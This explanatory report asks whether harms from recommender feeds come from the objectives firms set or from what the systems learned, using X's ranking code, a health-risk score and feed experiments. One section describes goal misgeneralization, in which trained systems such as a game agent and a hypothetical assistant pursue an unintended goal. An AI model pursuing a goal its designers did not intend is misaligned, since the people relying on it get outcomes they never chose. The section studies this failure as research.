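# Whether harms from deployed optimizers come from business objectives or learned behavior

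## How does a feed decide what to show, and what could be at fault when it does harm?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, such as posts, videos or products. The main feeds of Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok are recommender systems. Recommender systems are a type of optimizer, a program that picks the output that scores best on some measure from many possible outputs. Systems that choose which ads each person sees are also optimizers. Chatbots are optimizers in a looser sense, because their training rewards some answers over others. Critics have blamed all three for harm, and usually blame feeds for addiction, depression, misinformation and political polarization.

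If one of these charges is true, the company may have set its system a bad goal that the system pursued well. Or the goal may have been acceptable, but the system learned a behavior during training that nobody at the company asked for. Users and the people who write the posts could also be at fault. The cause matters for repairs because a company can rewrite a bad goal, but doing so may not change a behavior that came from the training data. Following a single post through a feed shows where each fault could arise.

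### One post on its way through X

X was the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in much detail. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. Its example is a reply written by a paying subscriber and scored for a viewer who does not follow the writer.

The reply must first become one of the roughly 1,700 candidate posts that X's software gathers each time somebody opens the "For You" feed. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. The rest come from about 35 sources that find posts elsewhere on the platform, using models of users' interests and whom they interact with. Simple rules then remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and anything older than 48 hours.

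The feed then uses predictors, which are trained models that estimate how likely a given user is to take a given action on a given item. For the reply, X's model produces 15 such estimates, including the chances that this viewer will like, answer or repost it. The model learns to make these estimates from records of past behavior, not from handwritten rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes this as, in effect, looking at how similar users treated similar posts. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years creates a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. The estimates are still rough because people are hard to predict. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and the predictions are much more accurate in aggregate than for any one person.

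A formula then combines the 15 numbers into one score. In the case that Bekavac and Mayer traced, two multipliers lower that score, one because the viewer does not follow the writer and one because the post is a reply. Each multiplier is 0.75 by default, so together they reduce the score to 0.5625 of its original value. If the reply still ranks high enough, it appears in the feed among advertisements and suggested accounts, and the viewer likes it, answers it or scrolls past.

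The feed records whatever the viewer does, and later versions of the predictor learn from that record. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) stress that recommendations can change what viewers want and what creators find worth making, and that the changed behavior then changes the recommendations. They argue that standard designs treat both viewers' and creators' preferences as fixed.

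### The ranking formula

The formula in the middle of this process is a weighted sum. With only three predictions it looks like this:

score = (like weight × P(like)) + (share weight × P(share)) + (reply weight × P(reply))

Each P is a predictor's estimate of the chance that this user will take that action. People at the firm set the weights. An invented example has two posts, a photo of a dog and a complaint about parking, with a like weight of 1 and a share weight of 2.

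| Post | P(like) | P(share) | P(reply) | Score if reply weight is 10 | Score if reply weight is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

A reply weight of 10 puts the complaint first, because people are four times as likely to reply to it as to the dog post, while a weight of 3 puts the dog post first. The posts, the viewer and the predictors are the same in both columns. The order flips at a reply weight of about 4.3, and someone at the firm decides whether to set the weight above or below that.

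Real weights can be just as lopsided. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives X's 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. Weights can also be negative. X (2026) states in the description accompanying its code that a predicted block, mute or report pushes a post down. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms adjust their weights often. X changed its published table soon after the 2023 release.

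X's 2025 code set all 30 ranking weights to a placeholder value of zero, so Bekavac and Mayer could establish which reactions X predicts but not which ones raise a post's ranking. X published its working values on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) reported the release under the headline *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times as valuable as a like"). Li and Gao note that the reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0.

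Adding up the predictions is also a decision. In a sum, enough expected quick likes can make up for having no expected replies, at a fixed ratio. Li and Gao think the decision to add matters more than the particular weights, since a firm could instead require a minimum number of expected replies before it distributes a post widely.

### What people choose and what the system learns

Li and Gao make a useful distinction between estimating how a user will react, which is a forecasting task, and deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. People chose the 48-hour limit, the list of sources, the actions to predict, the multipliers and the slots for advertisements. Training produced the estimates and the measure of similarity the software uses to find posts from strangers.

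The learned part has grown over time. In 2010, Facebook's engineers decided by hand how much a photo should count against a piece of text. Facebook's 2018 formula, called "meaningful social interactions", had no such setting. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's reconstruction, a model learned which types of post each user responds to, while people still set the weights for likes, comments and other reactions, along with a bonus for posts from friends and family. X claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its newer system, but this refers only to what goes into the predictor. The same description still includes a weighted sum, a set of filters and an adjustment for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, all designed by people.

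Some parts of a feed combine rules that engineers wrote with behavior that a model learned. X's 2025 code contains a filter that, when switched on, removes posts labeled as spam. Engineers wrote the filter, but the label comes from Grok, the company's language model, and the release contains no definition of spam. If the filter removes legitimate posts, the fault could lie with the instructions people gave Grok or with what Grok learned, and Bekavac and Mayer had no way to find out which.

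### Engagement as a proxy, and four levels of objective

Nearly all the predictions in these formulas concern engagement, meaning actions users take on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. Companies use engagement as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what they ultimately want, which is revenue, users who come back, and perhaps some civic good. They cannot choose each post by those goals directly, because nobody can trace the long-run effect of showing one post to one person at one moment. But they can soon observe whether that person reacts to it.

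Early recommender systems relied on ratings, a better proxy than clicks. The Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommender design, reports that one of the first recommenders asked readers of 1990s discussion groups to rate each post with a single keystroke, and that Netflix began with star ratings. Too few people rated things, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. Engagement also dominates recommendations at the BBC, which suggests that convenience, and not just advertising, explains much of the practice. Any proxy can diverge from what it stands for, and optimizing for it tends to widen the gap, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

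The claim that platforms maximize engagement is true in some sense, but it is ambiguous. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms and separates four levels at which a firm can pursue a goal.

| Level | How the firm uses it | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goals | Overall targets for the company or a team | Daily users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
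| Team goals | Over 6 to 12 months, a comparison between users who received a team's new features and a holdout group who did not | Change in daily users, views or content quality |
| Launch tests | An experiment of one to two weeks that informs whether a feature ships | Change in clicks, views or content quality |
| Ranking formula | The ordering of posts in each feed | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

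People choose all four, and "business objective" can refer to any of them, but the four can conflict. A company may want its users to still be there next year but approve features based on two weeks of clicks. Cunningham and colleagues explain that even a firm that sincerely wants to keep users for the long term has trouble turning that goal into weights. Finding the right weights by experiment takes many large, long tests, so firms can try only a few combinations. Finding them from existing data is easier but unreliable, because users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways the data do not show. The formula also often has hundreds of terms besides engagement, including scores for the quality of a post and predicted answers to survey questions.

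### Two ways for an optimizer to go wrong

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, distinguishes the two faults. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares what the designers want, the objective they wrote down and trained the system on, and how the system behaves. If the objective differs from what the designers want, they have misspecified the goal. If the objective is sound but the system's behavior departs from it, the problem lies in what the system learned.

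Clickbait is a familiar example of a misspecified goal. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and lurid thumbnails spread across the site until the company switched to expected watch time. The click predictor worked as intended. The Partnership on AI writes that clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks", so a more accurate predictor would have found more of it.

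This definition of misspecification depends on what the designers wanted, which limits its use for companies. If a firm wanted clicks, got them and sold advertising against them, its objective was not misspecified, even if its users were harmed. For tracing harm, a formula that fails the firm's own aims and an aim that was bad for users from the start both count as faults in the business objective.

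The other fault is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a system keeping its abilities in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers trained a program to play a video game in which the only reward came from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program still dodged obstacles and enemies, but it ran to the right-hand end and often went straight past the coin. The reward was correct throughout, but going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the program had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

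Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice likes to meet friends in restaurants, so the assistant books restaurants, and Alice is pleased. When the pandemic comes, Alice asks for video calls, but the assistant keeps pushing for a restaurant. Alice's feedback was always correct, but it fit both "meet where Alice prefers" and "meet in a restaurant" as long as the two coincided.

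Under both groups' definition, a system that breaks down or acts at random in a new situation has failed in a different way, because it no longer pursues anything competently. Shah and colleagues do not require the system to have anything like a desire, only that its behavior fit some other goal. They acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so the examples are little guide to how often it happens outside the laboratory.

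"Learned behavior" here means anything a trained system does because of its data, training and feedback that nobody at the firm specified. It includes pursuing a goal that conflicts with the firm's, but it also includes prediction errors. For example, a feed's predictor may guess poorly about speakers of a language that was rare in its training data. The predictor has no rival goal, yet it can do harm that no one at the firm ordered. If even a perfect optimizer of the firm's objective would cause a harm, that harm comes from the business objective.

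### What the feed studies count as harm

Some studies examine the content and measure how much of what people see is abusive or comes from untrustworthy sources. They usually rate the source instead of the claim. Li and Gao do so because nobody has yet checked a new post when the system must rank it. Other studies survey users. They may ask whether a single post was worth the time or whether the person wants more like it, then compare these stated preferences with clicks. They may also ask about experiences. For example, Meta has asked people whether they encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days.

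Satisfaction with the platform, general well-being and affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other) are further removed from the feed. These outcomes are the closest to the public debate and the hardest to change in experiments. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers by changing its ranking, but that raising general well-being was quite difficult. Averages can also hide harm to the people most at risk. A feed full of diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

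## What would count as evidence for one cause over the other?

Finding out whether a perfect optimizer of the firm's objective would cause the same harm means comparing three feeds. One is the feed as deployed, d. Another is a baseline, b, usually a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no predicted engagement. The last, p, is imaginary. It pursues the same objective as the deployed feed but makes no prediction errors, because it has perfect information about how every user would react to every post. If H is the amount of harm a feed does, on whatever measure a study uses, then:

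H(d) − H(b) = [H(p) − H(b)] + [H(d) − H(p)]

The left side is the harm that the deployed feed adds to the baseline. The first bracket is the part due to the objective, the harm a perfect optimizer would add. The second is the part due to learned behavior, the difference in harm between the deployed system and the perfect optimizer.

In an invented example, a chronological feed shows 2 toxic posts per 100, the deployed feed shows 12, and a perfect optimizer of the same engagement formula would show 9. The objective accounts for 7 of the 10 extra toxic posts, and what the system learned accounts for the other 3. Perfecting the predictors would bring the count down to 9, and reducing it further would require a different objective.

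The equation holds for any values because H(p) cancels out, so no experiment could refute it. H(p) is hard to find because nobody can build p, so researchers mostly have to rely on indirect signs. If harm stays level or rises as the predictors improve, the objective is the more likely cause. If harm falls when a better predictor serves the same objective, or if it is concentrated among users and posts that were rare in the training data, learned behavior is the more likely cause. The choice of baseline affects only the objective part, because H(b) does not appear in the second bracket. Replacing the chronological feed with a random one would therefore leave the learned part unchanged.

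### Estimating what a perfect optimizer would do

Researchers can calculate H(p) directly when the set of items is small and closed. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) includes a test in which AI agents build a news recommender that must choose 50 articles from 90, half of which are misinformation. A random choice would contain 25 misinformation articles on average. Ranking the articles by their actual views, as a perfect predictor of views would, gives a list with 36 misinformation articles, or 72%. The objective therefore accounts for the 22 percentage points above the random baseline. The view counts are synthetic, so this figure depends on assumptions about what people click on.

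On a real platform, nobody knows how users would have reacted to posts they never saw. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the posts users did see are a skewed sample. If a formula penalizes low quality, a low-quality post reaches users only when its predicted engagement is very high. Quality and engagement can therefore look negatively correlated among the posts shown, even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

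People also adapt to what they see. In a toy model from Dean and colleagues, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the latest video. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention. Doubling the quality doubles watch time at first. If the quality stays high, attention eventually doubles too, and watch time settles at four times its old level. A perfect optimizer can therefore produce different results when tested on last month's records than when tested after users have adjusted.

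When feedback makes small early differences grow, H(p) is a range of outcomes, so there may not be a single answer. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists and a chart ranked the songs by earlier downloads. The chart had no trained predictor, yet a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings because small early leads grew.

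Lerman nonetheless argues that the objective part is large. In Lerman's view, feeds work as designed and predict behavior well, but quick, emotional behavior is the easiest to predict, so a system rewarded for accurate prediction favors anger and envy over what people would choose on reflection. This is a plausible reason to expect a high H(p), but Lerman offers a framework and a research agenda and does not estimate H(p) for any platform.

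### When poor learning protects users

The learned part can be negative. Suppose the perfect engagement optimizer in the example would show 15 toxic posts instead of 9. The objective part is then 13, and the learned part is −3 because the deployed feed shows only 12. In this case prediction errors reduce the harm, and an engineer who fixed them would make the feed worse.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when this happens. Their main example is a score that predicts whether somebody who has been arrested will commit another crime. The training data record arrests, not crimes, so arrests serve as the proxy. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses but is more likely to be arrested again. If neighborhoods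 have little effect on behavior, adding the neighborhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

Their theorem covers any proxy. When a model gets additional information, its average squared error on the true outcome changes by:

G − 2C

G is the amount by which the new information reduces the error on the proxy. C is the average covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome, among people whom the old model could not tell apart. Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. If the proxy is the true outcome, C equals G and the error on the true outcome falls by G. If C is zero, that error rises by G. The new information reduces the error on the true outcome only when C is more than half of G.

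For a feed, the proxy is engagement, and the true outcome might be whether a post was worth the user's time. A better click predictor helps users only if what it newly learns about clicks is also informative enough about whether posts are worth their time.

### Dividing the harm between two repairs

A firm that wants to reduce harm can change the objective, improve the learner, or both. Suppose it considers ranking posts by predicted satisfaction instead of engagement. These numbers, again toxic posts per 100 shown, are also invented.

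| Objective | Real learner | Perfect learner |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 12 | 9 |
| Satisfaction | 6 | 5 |

Making both changes takes the feed from 12 to 5. The share of this drop attributed to each change depends on which is made first.

| Order | Credit to the new objective | Credit to the better learner |
|---|---|---|
| Objective first (12 → 6 → 5) | 6 | 1 |
| Learner first (12 → 9 → 5) | 4 | 3 |
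| Average of the two orders | 5 | 2 |

The orders give different results because the two causes interact. The real learner's mistakes add 3 toxic posts under the engagement objective but only 1 under the satisfaction objective. The difference of 2 is the interaction, harm that arises only when the engagement objective and the imperfect learner occur together. For example, a predictor might overestimate how many people will reply to insults, which matters much more if the formula gives replies a large weight. Either repair removes those 2 posts, so they are counted as the effect of whichever repair is made first.

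The bottom row splits the interaction evenly. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result by averaging what each participant adds over every possible order. It is a reasonable convention for dividing blame because it treats the causes symmetrically and its shares add up to the total. But 5 and 2 are products of this convention, not properties of the feed, and a firm that makes only one of the changes will not observe either figure.

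In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin makes the general case against assigning each cause a share of an outcome. He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of what he contributed. If one mixes mortar while the other lays bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. It would be equally absurd to credit some inches of a person's height to genes and the rest to environment.

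Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by measuring how much of the variation in height between people goes with differences in their genes. Lewontin replied that the result describes only the mix of genes and environments in the population they studied. A trait might show little genetic variation because genes hardly affect it, or because everyone in the sample has the same ones. Removing environmental variation can even increase the total variation, if everyone ends up in an environment where genetic differences matter more.

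The shares for a feed likewise apply only to one pair of objectives, one learner, and one set of users and posts. A new predictor or a flood of spam could change them even if the objective stayed the same.

Lewontin allowed one exception, when the causes simply add up. If the real learner showed 8 toxic posts under the satisfaction objective instead of 6, its mistakes would add 3 under either objective. Changing the objective would then remove 4 toxic posts and improving the learner would remove 3, whichever came first. But Lewontin warned that finding little interaction in a study doesn't justify assuming this, since studies over a narrow range of conditions usually underestimate interaction. A platform's test may compare a weight of 10 with a weight of 11, where the interaction could be negligible even if it is large for a switch from engagement to satisfaction.

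Lewontin wanted the norm of reaction, a table giving the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The four-cell table above is a small version for feeds. A firm that could fill it in would know the effect of each repair and would not need to assign each cause a share of the harm.

Lewontin's argument has held up well. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, judged several of its observations correct and still underappreciated after thirty years. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples blur effects with the measurable factors behind them, which hides how hard it is to identify the factors from the effects. The same difficulty arises with feeds, where we can know that a better learner would remove 3 toxic posts without knowing which records or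 inputs caused the old one's errors.

### Which objective stays fixed

So far "the objective" has meant the ranking formula. Firms also pursue goals at three higher levels, and p differs for each. Suppose the company's goal is to have as many users as possible still active in a year, and that a perfect optimizer of this goal would show 4 toxic posts per 100. The number of toxic posts per 100 is then 2 for the chronological feed, 4 for the perfect optimizer of the company goal, 9 for the perfect optimizer of the formula and 12 for the deployed feed.

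If we hold the formula fixed, the objective part is 7 and the learned part is 3, as before. If we instead hold the company's goal fixed, the objective part is only 2 and the remainder is 8. Only 3 of those 8 are learned behavior. The other 5 exist because people at the firm chose a formula that serves the company's own goal badly. An executive could therefore truthfully argue that the company's goal accounts for little of the harm, even though its formula accounts for most of it.

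The two positions also lead to different repairs. Better weights would close the gap of 5, and the company should want them anyway. The gap of 2 would remain, and the company would have to give up some of what it is trying to achieve to close it. A study that attributes part of a harm to the objective therefore needs to specify the level at which the objective is defined. The ranking formula is usually the easiest level to hold fixed because it exists as code.

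### What each kind of experiment changes

No feed experiment fills in the whole table. Each design changes one thing and so measures one comparison.

| Design | What changes | What it measures | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch ranking off | The baseline replaces the ranked feed | The objective part and the learned part together | 12 against 2 |
| Swap the objective | The weights, or the outcome that the predictor learns to estimate | The effect of the objective with a real learner | 12 against 6 |
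| Change the learner | The model, its inputs or its training data | The effect of learning under one objective | 12 against a number nearer 9 |
| Change users or supply | Who uses the system, or which posts it can choose from | How much the harm depends on people | No cell, since the table holds people fixed |

Switching ranking off is the design with the best-known examples, including the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram and the chronological group that Twitter maintained from 2016. In the example, this design measures the total of 10 but not how it splits into 7 and 3. Cunningham and colleagues add three cautions from the platforms' own long-running tests. The ranked feed uses many terms besides predicted engagement, so the comparison does not isolate engagement. The "chronological" feed usually keeps some quality filters and variety rules. Only the viewer's feed changes, so the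 people who write posts are still writing for an audience that mostly sees the ranked version.

Changing the objective comes closer to separating the causes. Examples include Facebook's test of removing quality scores from some users' formulas and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. But a new objective often comes with a weaker learner. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, and one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. If a feed optimized for satisfaction disappoints, the objective may be at fault, or the predictor may have had too few answers to learn from.

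The most direct test of learned behavior is to change the learner while keeping the objective fixed. Langosco and colleagues did this in their video game by moving the coin during training without changing the reward. Outsiders can rarely do this with a feed because they would need access to the predictors and the training data. MusicLab is a simple case for studying changes in the users, because separate groups of people used the same chart.

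### A health-risk score that predicted the wrong thing

The cleanest example of an objective swap comes from medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial score that hospitals used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such scores covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra care program automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider the program for their other patients above the 55th.

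The program was for people with complex health needs, but the model's label, meaning the outcome it learned to predict, was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

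The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so poor prediction doesn't explain the gap. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because Black patients had less access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were.

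The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the label. None of the models used race as an input.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
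| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new group also accounted for less of the total cost, a drawback for anyone trying to target spending. Since the method and the data stayed fixed, the change must come from the label. The result still doesn't measure H(p) directly, because predictions can be equally accurate for two groups without being perfectly accurate. But the cost predictions were right on average for both groups, so learning errors can explain little of the racial gap.

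The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers kept the model and its training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Optum nonetheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The company argued that the cost score was one of many inputs and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. This shifts part of the responsibility to the people who use the system, and the hospital's records show that doctors had the opportunity to correct the score but corrected very little of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have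 given 18.3%, and the difference is well within chance. Choosing the patients whom the illness model predicted to be sickest at each score would have given 26.9%.

New York regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. Their letter, quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

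Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a badly chosen proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. A developer who checks such a model against its own label will find that it works, so the check has to use another measure of what the program is for. This need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a tool that could identify the least biased of the three labels from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

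Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later changed the learner in the same case, keeping cost as the target but varying the inputs. They trained two models on the data that Obermeyer's team had released. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model would have enrolled had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every program size, the model with more inputs would have enrolled fewer of these patients and fewer Black patients. The released records are synthetic imitations of the real ones, so the size of the effect in an actual hospital could differ.

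## What happens when the ranking is switched off?

The best-known test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen volunteers from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months and left the others on the ranked feed. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

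Meta, which owns both platforms, ran the project jointly with outside academics, who had the final say over the text. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had limited the researchers' independence by setting the agenda.

### Different posts, similar opinions

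People on the chronological feed spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. On Facebook, the share of political content in their feeds rose by about 15% and the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The share from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences rose.

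Ranking therefore made the feed less civil but more trustworthy. Chronological users also spent less time on Facebook. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion, they still saw about a third more untrustworthy posts overall (1.7 × 0.8 = 1.36) and fewer than half as many uncivil ones.

Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization (how far apart the two sides are on policy), political knowledge or political participation, including whether people said they had voted. Dean Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, points to a possible exception in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*. Before the results were weighted to represent US users as a whole, the chronological group scored 0.035 standard deviations (SD) lower on news knowledge. A standard deviation is the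 usual spread of a measure across people, and by a common rule of thumb, 0.1 SD is a small effect.

These null results rule out small effects better than tiny ones. Eckles had predicted effects of 0.02 SD or less on the survey measures, and the standard errors were 0.01 SD or more. With a standard error of 0.01 SD, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.02 SD only about half the time, but would almost always detect one of 0.1 SD. Three months without ranking probably had very little average effect on polarization.

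The researchers gave several reasons why ranking might still matter. Three months may be too short, and the United States may be unusual. The chronological group also kept seeing posts from friends whose own feeds were still ranked. But two companion experiments on Facebook also produced no measurable change in polarization. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third.

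### Emergency measures during the experiment

Facebook's ranked feed, which served as the control, was altered for much of the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The original paper did not report these changes, which came partway through the experiment's run from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

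Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. The researchers argue that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the trustworthiness gap between the two feeds. Readers who overlook those changes might conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

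Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient, because the system changed during the study. They concede that their own estimate is rough. They rated news outlets, while the original study counted any post from a user with two or more reports as untrustworthy. The two studies' dates overlap only partly, and a surge of election rumors may have hidden some of the drop.

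A rough calculation suggests that the objection weakens the content finding without reversing it. The original study found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. If the chronological share is 100, the ranked share is about 59. Undoing a 24% drop raises it to about 78, which is still below 100. This probably overcorrects, because the experiment had already been running for almost six weeks when the drop began. The null results on attitudes are harder to correct, because leaving Facebook's everyday feed might have had a larger effect than leaving the emergency version, and the experiment cannot show how much larger.

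People at Meta chose these measures, so the measures count as part of the objective. The ranked group therefore had at least two different objectives during the study, and the published comparison averages over them.

### Switching ranking on and off at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching ranking on as well as off, whereas the Meta study only switched it off. X let users choose between a ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers could run the experiment without X's help. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

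Before the study, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment moved about half of each group to the other feed. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on switching ranking on (1,206 people) and one on switching it off (3,759 people).

Switching ranking on moved people's views 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current political news. Switching ranking off changed the same index by 0.017 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

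The averages for the four groups show the asymmetry.

| Measure | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average, from 0 to 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |

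After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed and people who had left it both gave much the same answers as those who had used it throughout. Only the people who had stayed on the chronological feed gave clearly different answers.

This does not overturn the Meta study's result on polarization, because neither switch at X significantly affected affective polarization or party identification. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions about current events and policy priorities, which may shift more easily than party loyalty. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

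The result is relevant to harm because it shows that a deployed feed can change people's political opinions within weeks, which the Meta study had given reason to doubt. A more conservative opinion is not in itself a harm.

### What X's ranked feed showed

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Comparing the two feeds for the same person at the same time shows directly what ranking changed.

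| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the ranked feed also had more likes, averaging 13,212 against 2,781. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, in a sample of users that was 46% Democratic and 21% Republican. But ranking increased the conservative share by 2.9 percentage points and the liberal share by only 1.0, after adjustment for differences between users and survey waves. Ranking increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents.

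The largest change was in news: posts from news organizations fell by more than half, and posts from activists and entertainers filled much of the space. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* (2025) suggests that right-leaning accounts may gain from X's ranking because of how they behave and the attention they get from X's owner, Elon Musk, rather than because of their politics as such.

### The follows that remain

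Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among participants who shared their account names, those who switched to the ranked feed became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, and follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on the types of accounts people followed. Someone who follows an activist they found through the ranked feed will continue to see that activist's posts in a chronological feed.

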